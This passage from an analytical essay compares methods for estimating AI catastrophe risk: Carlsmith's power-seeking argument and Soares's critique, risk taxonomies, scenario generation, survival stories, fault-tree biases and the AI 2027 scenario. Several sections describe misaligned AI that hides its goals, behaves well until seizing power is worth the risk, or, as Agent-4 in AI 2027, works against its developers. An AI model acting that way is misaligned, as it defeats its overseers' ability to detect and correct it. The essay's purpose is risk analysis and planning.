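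Writing out the chain also shows what AI contributes to it. When Chin wrote in September 2025, no one had credibly claimed that AI models had suggested previously unknown ways of making a biological weapon, so the danger was that they could make the existing steps easier. Researchers disagreed about how much language models alone made these steps easier. Chin thought the risk was clearer when an attacker could combine them with specialised biological tools.

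Chin compares the scenario with the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the person responsible had expert knowledge and access to sophisticated laboratory equipment. AI could make such attacks more common by reducing the need for expertise, though an attacker would still have to produce the agent. To turn Chin's chain into a model of an existential catastrophe, a planner would have to add what may be the least likely steps, in which the disease spreads despite attempts to stop it and the survivors never recover.

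The same format works less well for some of Chin's other risks. For war between states, the hazard is a tense international situation, and Chin writes that almost any event could set it off. A planner can therefore work on relations between states but has no particular event to prevent. For sudden loss of control, Chin takes the chain from a work of fiction. Chin acknowledges that each flowchart covers only one scenario and includes no probabilities.

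### What a planner gains from the steps

Several of Carlsmith's premises could be made less likely, though he does not discuss which measures would reduce the risk. Researchers could lower the probability of the third by making safe systems easier to build, and regulators could lower that of the fourth by stopping companies from deploying systems they do not understand. Halving the probability of any one premise halves the total if the later probabilities stay the same, but they may change. Suppose better testing halves the fourth probability by catching the clumsier systems, but the systems that pass are better at hiding, so the fifth rises from 40% to 60%. The total then falls by a quarter instead of a half.

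A planner can also use the steps to decide what to monitor. Carlsmith thinks that before any catastrophe, people might see deployed AI systems stealing money, seizing control of infrastructure or manipulating large numbers of people. If companies kept deploying similar systems afterwards, that would be a reason to raise the probabilities of the later premises, while effective government rules would be a reason to lower them. An absence of incidents is harder to interpret, because a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years while openly seeking power was not yet worth the risk of being caught.

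Another benefit is that people can dispute the premises one at a time, whereas overall probabilities alone would not show them where they disagree. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, puts the six premises at 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%, over 13 times Carlsmith's original estimate. The third and fifth premises together account for a factor of more than five of the difference, and the other four for a factor of about two and a half.

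Their exchange about the fifth premise shows how this can work. Soares doubted that many AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone, so he thought the world would probably not get a warning on that scale. He also expected people to waste any warning they did get. He thought even the COVID-19 pandemic would not persuade governments to ban research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed to how strongly people had reacted to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He would expect research bans and intense international cooperation if an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it. Soares accepted that such an event might be enough, but thought it unlikely, because few systems would be dangerous enough to cause it and still weak enough to stop.

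By the end of the exchange, much of their disagreement about this premise was about the size of the gap between an AI system that can do enormous damage and one that can take over. Researchers can study the size of this gap directly. Carlsmith said he had been considering changing his fifth premise to reflect a closer link between doing such damage and taking over.

### Whether long chains give answers that are too low

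Soares also objects to Carlsmith's method because of what he calls the multi-stage fallacy. If someone splits an event into *n* steps and tries to seem reasonably uncertain about each, the probabilities will tend towards 50% and their product towards 1 in 2ⁿ. Six steps then give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, whatever the event is. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps.

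The multiplication is correct, because Carlsmith made each probability conditional on the earlier premises. But people find it hard to imagine having learned that the earlier premises were true, so they may judge the later ones without taking the earlier ones into account.

Multiplying the chances of each step as if the steps were independent can produce a large error, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will improve in sudden jumps. Each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening if it does, and a 10% chance if it does not. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But someone who learns that the first step has happened should strongly suspect sudden jumps, and should put the second at 82% and, if that happens too, the third at 89%. The correct chance of all three is 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

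Dependence between steps can also lower the overall probability. If AI systems prove very hard to make safe, developers and governments may notice and become more careful, which would make the later steps less likely. Carlsmith allows for such reactions in his fourth and fifth premises. A planner therefore can't assume that multiplying the steps' probabilities always gives too low an estimate.

Carlsmith anticipated the objection and restated his argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he already knew the longer version well and tried to keep the two consistent. He also reversed the argument by estimating the chance that each premise would be false. Soares replies that this does not help, since any one false premise is still enough for humanity to survive. He suggests also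 trying a version in which survival requires several things at once. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that proves fairly easy, and researchers who take it seriously and handle it competently. At probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity's chance of surviving is only 22.5%. Soares does not offer those numbers as his own view, but they show that assigning a moderate probability to each step can support pessimism as easily as optimism.

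Carlsmith replies to Soares that some predictions do require many separate things to happen. One example is the prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. This deserves a tiny probability, and treating it as one step would hide the reason. Carlsmith thinks analysts need judgement to divide an argument in the right places. If a single cause drives several premises, they should make that cause a premise too. He also sees little real-world connection between how hard alignment is and how well society responds, though someone who had been badly wrong about one might have reason to doubt their judgement about the other.

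Soares's own figures suggest that the number of steps matters less than he fears. He got 69% by multiplying his probabilities for the same six premises as Carlsmith, and 77% with Carlsmith's three-premise version. The eight-point difference is small compared with the gap between him and Carlsmith, though he thinks both of his figures are somewhat too low, for the reasons he gives against Carlsmith. A planner could use his objection as a reason to check an estimate by several methods, but most of the disagreement is about AI, and no method of combining the premises will settle it.

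### Routes outside the model

A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false, so Carlsmith acknowledges that his figure is a lower bound. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that lacked one of the APS abilities might seek power anyway. He would add one or two percentage points to cover such cases. Soares gives some weight to surprising routes that do not meet one of Carlsmith's conditions. Carlsmith does not think these account for close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI, because almost any story of such a catastrophe includes great damage and a complete loss of human power. Most of the main stories also include strong incentives and a hard alignment problem.

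Carlsmith leaves out other pathways, including those in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. He says at the start that he is examining one specific worry among many, and he doesn't offer his 5% as the total risk from AI, so the omission is not a serious fault. An engineer's estimate of the chance that a flood will destroy a bridge can be correct even though it leaves out earthquakes. Barrett and Baum also say explicitly that they cover only AI that improves itself, which Carlsmith's argument does not require. Even two models of AI takeover can therefore cover different scenarios, so a planner can't simply add their results or use one to check the other.

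The choice between a targeted measure and a broad one depends on the modelled pathway's share of the total risk, so it would be a mistake to treat the pathways without a model as if they carried none. If the total risk from AI were 6%, Carlsmith's original 5% would be most of it, and a planner would have good reason to concentrate on power-seeking systems. If the total were 30%, his 5% would be only a sixth of it, and a measure that slightly reduced the risk from every pathway might well prevent more. The planner can't learn from Carlsmith's model which total is closer to the truth, however carefully she revises its six premises.

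## Listing the pathways and estimating what is missing

To work out one pathway's share of the total risk, a planner needs some idea of what else contributes to it. Researchers usually start by listing pathways, or by choosing categories broad enough to cover them all. They then have to judge how much the list leaves out, which has proved much harder.

### Sorting by cause or by how the harm develops

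Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort the dangers into four categories according to their cause.

- **Malicious use:** someone intends the harm, such as a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen.
- **AI race:** competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or to hand over control to them.
- **Organisational risks:** the organisations that build and run AI have accidents, or let a dangerous system leak.
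- **Rogue AIs:** people lose control of systems more intelligent than they are.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest remedies for each category: better biosecurity and restricted access for malicious use; regulation and international coordination for a race; audits and information security for accidents; and technical research for rogue systems. A planner can use the categories to check whether she has neglected a whole class of measures.

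Convergence Analysis thinks these categories probably include every plausible pathway to an existential catastrophe, along with many lesser harms. That may be right, but only because the categories are so broad, and a plan based on them can still miss pathways. Malicious use, for example, includes attacks with weapons that nobody has imagined yet, and a planner who spends her whole misuse budget on biosecurity has not prepared for them. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples of malicious use are only the ones they can foresee.

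Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, divides pathways by how the harm develops. In her decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In her accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions in different parts of society. These disruptions reinforce one another and gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

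She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Fake material has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals can break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this would end civilisation by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

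Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but little reason to expect it to be permanent, since societies recovered from the pandemic.

Her distinction cuts across the four categories. Hendrycks and colleagues would put the attack on the power grids under malicious use and the mass unemployment under the AI race. A government that followed their scheme might give the two problems to different departments, with nobody studying how one makes the other worse. Kasirzadeh describes a similar difficulty, the "risk fragmentation problem", in which separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps where harm can build up unnoticed.

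Her two hypotheses also leave gaps. A terrorist could use an AI design tool to cause a lethal pandemic without superintelligence, and people could permanently lose their influence without any collapse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) combines the two approaches by separating misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, then dividing the systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones. It covers race dynamics and accidents in a separate part, with indifference and unpredictability, while Hendrycks and colleagues give race dynamics and accidents a category each. Even researchers with similar worries can therefore produce lists of different lengths.

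### Generating scenarios from parameters

A planner can list the uncertain features of the future and combine their possible values into scenarios, instead of collecting stories of catastrophe. Convergence Analysis calls these features strategic parameters. The economist Anton Korinek, for example, used one parameter, the time until AGI, with three values. Combining these with Anthropic's three levels of difficulty for technical safety would produce nine scenarios.

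Combinations of parameters can matter more than the individual parameters. For example, someone might want AGI to arrive later if alignment is hard, but sooner if it is easy. Hua and Belfield studied how well European competition law would work as AI develops. Their parameters had 486 possible combinations, which was too many to examine, so they mostly considered one parameter at a time and could not look for interactions like this.

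Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*, used 14 parameters, including how quickly AI improves, who leads its development, and how well companies coordinate on safety. The parameters had 47 possible values in total, which gave 15,116,544 combinations, so many that spending one minute on each would take almost 29 years without a break.

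Kilian and colleagues therefore asked experts for forecasts on each parameter. They then used General Morphological Analysis, a computational method for finding sets of values that fit together, to identify four scenarios that best captured clusters in the answers. They called these "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence", and wrote a description of each.

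This reduction assumes that experts know which developments tend to occur together. Convergence Analysis points out that the four scenarios are only as reliable as the forecasts behind them, and experts have a poor record of forecasting AI. The scenarios may describe how groups of experts think better than they describe the future. The method also favours combinations that many experts find plausible, but a catastrophe might come from one that most consider unlikely. A planner could reduce this problem by checking the discarded combinations for any that would be unusually dangerous.

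She would still find only combinations of what the researchers entered. One of the 14 parameters is the main class of risk, and Kilian and colleagues recognise four classes: misuse, accidents, structural risks and risks from AI agents themselves. None of the 15 million combinations can contain a fifth. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) notes that scenario analysis in general gives no guidance on choosing the driving forces, so it depends largely on what the participants know. Saeri and colleagues recruited experts from different fields, regions and kinds of organisation, which should make shared blind spots less likely. But they asked the panel to rate a list of risks, so the ratings cannot cover any risk missing from that list.

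### What a takeover-only list leaves out

Some researchers have tried to estimate how much risk a planner would miss by considering only loss of control. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest, models catastrophes that would follow if developers built AGI by 2070.

The model starts with the total risk. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period by 2100, and a 46% chance that, if a global catastrophe occurred, AI would be the cause. Multiplying these gives about 17%. The researchers divided this by 65%, their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070, and got 26%.

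They then divided the 26% using a tree with four branching points: whether competition is intense, whether AI improves quickly, whether one system or several dominate, and whether AI is aligned. For each of the 16 resulting situations, they estimated how likely a catastrophe was to involve loss of control and how likely humanity was to recover. The table gives the results, with small differences due to rounding.

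| Outcome, given AGI by 2070 | Loss of control | Other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent catastrophe | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable catastrophe | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| All catastrophes | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

About 6 of the 12 percentage points of existential risk therefore come from causes other than loss of control. These causes account for an even larger share of all catastrophes, but the researchers thought humanity would be more likely to recover from the catastrophes they produce. They advised Open Philanthropy to work on nuclear war and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely, for example by encouraging nuclear states to give their leaders more time to decide whether to launch.

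The even split is not well supported. The researchers used single guesses instead of ranges and said they had not had time to test their main claims thoroughly. The split is also sensitive to the figure for loss of control. Carlsmith's revised estimate for power-seeking AI alone was over 10%. If a planner put 10% in the first column and kept 6.0% for other causes, those causes would make up 37.5% of the existential risk instead of 51%.

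The tree formally covers every catastrophe, because any that does not involve loss of control counts as having another cause. But someone still has to estimate how likely those other causes are, and can only do so by thinking of examples. The boundary between loss of control and other causes is also somewhat arbitrary. If a misaligned system spread false information that led to a nuclear war, the catastrophe would count entirely as loss of control, even though better safeguards on nuclear weapons might have prevented it.

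### Counting the ways humanity could survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity could survive AI rather than how AI could destroy it. They start with an argument whose two premises are that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe four main ways this could happen.

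1. **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. **Alignment:** the goals of powerful AI systems prevent them from destroying humanity.
4. **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity.

The estimate multiplies the chances that each of four barriers fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. It therefore doesn't require a list of pathways, and it leaves open whether destruction would come through weapons, a virus or gradual economic disempowerment. If each barrier has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all four fail is 6.25%. That rises to about 66% if each has only a 10% chance of working, and falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance.

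Cappelen and colleagues think 90% is far too optimistic. A ban would need competing states and companies to agree, and oversight would have to be nearly perfect for thousands of years. They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. To put the risk at 5% or lower, even someone who is 80% sure of a plateau would have to be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if AI did become extremely powerful.

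This approach usefully forces optimists to explain what they expect to save humanity. But leaving out a way to survive makes the estimated risk too high, the opposite of the error caused by leaving out a pathway to catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that they could add a category for other survival stories. A fifth barrier with a 20% chance of working after the other four had failed would reduce the estimate from 6.25% to 5%.

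The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh identifies a gap that would make the estimate too low. Drawing on Kasirzadeh, she argues that a technical plateau would not protect people from accumulative harm, because widespread use of less powerful AI could still make institutions fragile. She compares this to banks that gradually cut their cash reserves and seemed able to withstand shocks until the reserves became too small. If a technical plateau had a 50% chance, and there were still a 5% chance of an accumulative catastrophe after it, this would add 2.5 percentage points to the 6.25%. Even a list of ways to survive therefore depends on someone thinking of the pathways each barrier must block.

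Planning around different survival stories can also lead to conflicting measures. A serious accident might persuade governments to ban dangerous research, so Cappelen and colleagues suggest preparing to use accidents to build support for a ban. They add that preventing an accident can have a hidden downside if it makes a ban less likely, whereas someone who relies on oversight would want to prevent as many accidents as possible. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who deliberately left room for an accident would be using its victims as a means to an end. She also doubts that accumulative harm would always produce a useful warning, since a system can seem robust until shortly before it fails.

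### How uncertainty affects each framing

Multiplying moderate probabilities makes catastrophe look fairly unlikely both in Carlsmith's argument, where it requires six premises to be true, and in Cappelen and colleagues' list of ways to survive, where it requires all four to fail. Multiplication makes survival look unlikely only when survival requires several things at once, as in the version that Soares suggested.

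Suppose a model has four steps, and a planner thinks each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. In a typical case, two steps have a 10% chance and two have a 90% chance, so the chance of completing all four is 0.8%. If the four steps lead to catastrophe, that is the chance of catastrophe. If humanity needs all four to survive, the chance of catastrophe is 99.2%. Averaging over every combination changes these two estimates to 6.25% and 93.75%. Doubt about any step lowers the estimated chance of completing them all, so the estimated risk is much lower when the steps lead to catastrophe than when they are needed for survival.

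This changes if the doubts have a common source, like the sudden jumps in the earlier example. Suppose the planner thinks one of two people is right but cannot say which: the optimist who puts 90% on every survival story, or the pessimist who puts 10% on every one. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe average about 33%, over five times what she would get by assigning 50% to each story. If survival instead required all four steps, the same kind of doubt would lower the chance of catastrophe from about 94% to 67%.

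### Missing branches in a fault tree

Barrett and Baum included "other" boxes in their fault tree for methods they had not identified. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had already tested how well people estimate the probability of whatever such a box covers.

Psychologists showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Other groups did the same with pruned trees, each missing three of the named branches. Failures of those three kinds now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen by the total that people gave those branches in the full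 tree.

| Tree | Share given to "all other problems" | Share implied by the full tree |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 8% | 8% |
| Without starting system, ignition and vandalism | 14% | 47% |
| Without battery, fuel system and other engine problems | 23% | 61% |

People who saw a pruned tree gave the last branch more probability, but not nearly enough. They gave most of the removed branches' probability to the other branches they could still see. Experienced car mechanics made the same kind of mistake. The experiment compared groups with one another and not with repair records, so the answers for the full tree may also have been wrong. But the groups' estimates for the branches they all saw should have matched, because removing a branch from a diagram doesn't change how often a car's battery fails.

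A mechanic can remember a repair that the diagram leaves out. AI researchers are probably in a worse position, because they have no past existential catastrophes to remember. A researcher who thinks a list of AI pathways is nearly complete may therefore be failing to think of the missing ones.

A longer list can cause the opposite mistake. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein also found that people gave a branch more weight when it was split in two. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler studied this effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They asked students to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average answers added up to 73%.

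Donald Redelmeier and colleagues found a similar effect among doctors in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995). They described a patient with abdominal pain and showed some doctors a short list of diagnoses ending with "none of the above". Those doctors assigned "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Other doctors saw a list that named three more diagnoses, and they assigned those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%.

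A planner who estimates the risks of biological, chemical, cyber and drone attacks separately may get a higher total than if she had estimated the risk of misuse as a whole. If she gives every pathway equal weight, splitting a category also increases its share of the total. However, Steven Sloman and colleagues found in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking* (2004) that naming unusual examples could make people rate a category as less likely. Many AI pathways sound unusual, so it is hard to predict whether naming them would raise or lower an estimate. A planner could estimate each category both as a whole and in parts. A large gap between the two estimates would suggest that the wording was affecting them.

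### How the list has grown since 2014

Kasirzadeh treats Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as a leading example of the conventional account, in which a misaligned superintelligence causes a catastrophe. Researchers have since set out many other pathways in detail. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment, and Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explained in *AI-Enabled Coups* how a small group could use AI to seize power.

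In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) describes a pathway in which harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment make one another worse until they amount to a catastrophe. He finds this pathway plausible even under assumptions that exclude most of the classic takeover stories: no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent has limitless ambitions.

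Some of this growth is new names and more detail. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that people might become dependent on AI, and that surveillance and censorship could make a concentration of power irreversible. Bostrom's book has a chapter on worlds with many competing AI systems. Kasirzadeh traces the fear that machines might dominate people back to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863. Bales notes that anyone can divide a harm more finely, for example by separating the disinformation that people spread on Monday from what they spread on Tuesday. The number of entries on a list is therefore a poor measure of how much risk it covers.

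A more useful test is whether a new entry calls for different measures. Gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups both do. A planner in 2014 who worked only on alignment would have been unprepared for either, and might have made a coup easier by giving the plotters more reliable systems. This is good evidence that a list limited to AI takeover left out something important.

The growth of the list of pathways is evidence that earlier lists were incomplete, but it is weaker evidence that today's list is. Researchers may have found the most likely pathways first, in which case later additions would account for less and less of the risk. The list may also have grown simply because more people are working on the subject. But researchers could hardly have described some pathways before they knew what kind of AI people would build, and future systems may create pathways that researchers can't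 yet describe for the same reason.

Ecologists sometimes use the overlap between separate surveys to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. Suppose two teams used this method for pathways to AI catastrophe, and each listed ten, with eight appearing on both lists. The standard estimate of the total would be 10 × 10 ÷ 8, or 12.5, and the teams would already have found 12. If only two appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 50, and the teams would have found 18. However, the method assumes that the teams work independently. AI researchers read the same books and papers, so their lists could overlap almost completely even if they had all missed the same pathways. The method also estimates only the number of pathways, not their likelihood, and a single missing pathway could carry more risk than all the others.

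### Reserving probability for unlisted pathways

A planner can still set aside some probability for pathways that nobody has listed. Let *S* be the combined probability of the listed pathways, and *r* the share of the total risk that she thinks comes from unlisted ones. The total risk *P* is then

*P* = *S* / (1 − *r*).

If the listed pathways add up to 11.7%, as in the 2023 model, and unlisted pathways make up 10% of the total, the total is 13%. It rises to 16.7% if unlisted pathways make up 30% of the total, and to 23.4% if they make up half.

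A planner could choose *r* in several ways, all of them poor. In the 2023 model, a takeover-only list would miss about half of the existential risk, but that figure is a guess, and current lists include much more than takeover. In the car experiment, people should have given "all other problems" about three times the share they did, so a planner whose instinct is to reserve 10% might try 30%. But the psychologists had deliberately removed large branches, and nobody knows whether the list of AI pathways is missing branches that large. Carlsmith added one or two percentage points, but only for other routes to a takeover.

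A planner also cannot test her estimate of the missing pathways against experience, as an insurer can by checking how many past claims came from causes missing from its original list of risks. More data about today's systems might reveal a new pathway, but she still would not know how many remained.

The planner may not need a precise estimate of *r*. In the earlier example, a targeted measure that removed 20% of the risk from one pathway was better than a broad measure that removed 5% from every pathway if the targeted pathway held more than a quarter of the total risk. In the 2023 model, loss of control holds about 49% of the listed risk, so its share of the total would fall below a quarter only if *r* were greater than about 49%. A planner who was sure that *r* was below 40% could choose the targeted measure without estimating *r* more precisely. But if the broad measure removed 8% of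 the risk, it would be the better choice once *r* rose above about 18%, and she would have much more reason to refine her estimate.

These calculations also assume that the broad measure works as well against unlisted pathways as against listed ones, which nobody can test directly. If the original broad measure worked only against listed pathways, it would prevent about 0.6 percentage points of risk, compared with 1.1 for the targeted measure, no matter how much probability the planner had reserved for unlisted ones.

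## Planning from a single detailed scenario

Many planners choose one possible future and describe it in detail because a list of the known pathways leaves out who would be in charge, how long they would have and what equipment they would need. Setting aside some probability for unlisted pathways doesn't tell planners what to prepare either. Some planners use the scenario to test an existing plan, which can be useful even if the scenario never comes true. Others build a plan on the assumption that events will go roughly as described, and that plan may fail if they don't.

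### Testing plans against invented events

Insurers in the United States have to estimate what hypothetical terrorist attacks would cost them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes one exercise in which a car bomb spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. The instructions specify the street corner, the wind and the contaminated area. Each insurer estimates its losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical costs.

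An insurer may model a bomb at a specific street corner without expecting one there, because it needs an address to add up its losses. It may then discover that it has sold too many policies in one district, which is useful to know even if the district is later hit by an earthquake instead.

### Nearcasting

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, uses a method he calls nearcasting. He wanted to know which work to fund, but many actions that help under one theory of how AI will develop do harm under another. For example, someone who mainly fears misaligned AI may want careful developers to slow down, while someone who mainly fears that the wrong government will develop advanced AI first may want them to speed up.

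Karnofsky makes the problem more manageable by asking what people should do if transformative AI, meaning AI that could dramatically speed up science and technology, arrived in a world otherwise much like today's. He calls this "nearcasting", after "nowcasting", in which a forecaster estimates who would win an election held today. That is easier than predicting who will win the actual election.

His main example is an imaginary company called Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they could build transformative AI within about a year. They would train it largely by having people approve or disapprove of its work on many kinds of task, and they would understand little of what happened inside it. They could hold it back for 6 to 24 months without a less careful competitor overtaking them. With these details fixed, a planner can ask what Magma should do with the extra months, a question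 that would be hard to answer if the company and date were unspecified.

Karnofsky hopes analysts can start from such a scenario and then adjust their advice for ways the real future might differ. They could also repeat the exercise as the world changes and see whether their advice changes. He adds that people will have the least time to react if transformative AI arrives soon, which should make thinking ahead especially valuable.

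This last argument depends on how much more valuable preparation is if transformative AI arrives soon. If the chance of that is 20%, a later arrival is four times as likely, so preparing for an early arrival should take priority only if the same effort would do more than four times as much good. It might, because people can postpone some of the work for a later arrival, but Karnofsky himself calls the benefits of nearcasting speculative.

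Nobody can check a nearcast as quickly as an election forecast. Karnofsky expects any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight. He also acknowledges that in the Magma scenario, the world would have to change extremely quickly from familiar to radically different, and he thinks reality will probably differ from the scenario on this point.

The route to AGI could affect which preparations matter most. *The first type of transformative AI?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares two routes. If AGI arrives in a world much like ours, preparing to automate safety research seems especially important. If AI transforms the economy first, it will already be a much bigger political issue by the time AGI arrives, and governments may be struggling to keep up with industry. A funder who had thought only about the Magma scenario might neglect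 the second situation.

### AI 2027 and its two endings

*AI 2027* (2025), by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and colleagues, tells a longer and more specific story. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 as it uses AI to speed up its own research. By the end of 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain's systems are better than the best people at every cognitive task. The team drew on existing trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They describe the scenario as their best guess and say they aimed for predictive accuracy, not a recommendation. They acknowledge that it is only one of many possible futures.

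The story splits after OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using Agent-4. According to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a Croatian summary of a Guardian report, AI then destroys humanity by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres.

In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain stops using Agent-4 and develops safer systems. The team wrote this ending second, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that successful alignment would by default leave power with a small group of technology magnates and senior US officials, though he expects them to be too divided to rule as outright dictators. Even the more hopeful ending therefore partly resembles another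 of the pathways, in which a few people seize power.

The team say that writing out the whole story made them notice questions they had missed, and planners can use the details in the same way. In the story, for example, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with the UK's AI Security Institute before deploying them. But the company counts only external releases as deployment, so the institute knows nothing about the more powerful models that OpenBrain uses internally. A regulator who reads this can check whether a real agreement has the same loophole. Closing it would help against both a misaligned system and executives who wanted to use a secret model to gain power.

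### Comparing the scenario with events

Because *AI 2027* contains dates and numbers, people can measure its errors. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, estimated that progress on the quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. The best score on one coding benchmark reached 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

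The 65% also depended on how the graders combined the results. They averaged within categories first, because 7 of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the average. Averaging the individual predictions directly gave 75%.

By August 2026, the same team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even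 their most aggressive model had put the probability of that much acceleration by November at less than 4%.

Naam reaches a different conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He argues that the tasks AI systems can handle in real research are much shorter than *AI 2027* projected, and that the gap is growing. The two findings are compatible, since AI could speed up a research team considerably without being able to finish a long project alone. But they show that even the pace of progress is hard to judge when different measures of it disagree.

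All these comparisons test how quickly AI is advancing but provide little evidence about the route to catastrophe. Both endings of *AI 2027* follow the same events until the story divides, so a perfect score for 2025 and 2026 would be equally consistent with the extinction ending and the slowdown ending. It would also be consistent with a future in which terrorists misused the same systems. A LessWrong commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that graders can check benchmark scores and revenue but can't grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

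A few of the predictions do concern the route. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the graders thought the leading US company was at most two months ahead in early 2026. A smaller lead would make it harder for a company to slow down alone, as it must in the hopeful ending. The scenario also had China combining its AI projects under government control in mid-2026, but the team had seen no sign of this by August. These misses may be more useful to a planner than the overall percentage, because they bear on who could stop a dangerous project.

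### Why added detail can mislead

People often find a more detailed story more believable, even though extra detail makes it less likely to come true. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied this mistake, which they called the conjunction fallacy, in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. In one version of the experiment, 85% of students thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The students' answer can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

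Experienced forecasters gave similarly inconsistent answers. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people, most of whom did forecasting or planning for a living, to estimate the probability of events in the following year. One group's average estimate was 0.14% for the United States and the Soviet Union suspending diplomatic relations. Another group's average was 0.47% for the same suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland.

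The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. The mention of an invasion may have made an unlikely event seem too plausible, or the first group may have forgotten that an invasion could cause a suspension and so estimated too low. The car mechanics made the second kind of mistake when they overlooked causes missing from a diagram. A detailed scenario can therefore correct people's estimate of the general danger while making them too confident in that particular story.

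Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) reports that they were then more likely to expect the result they had imagined.

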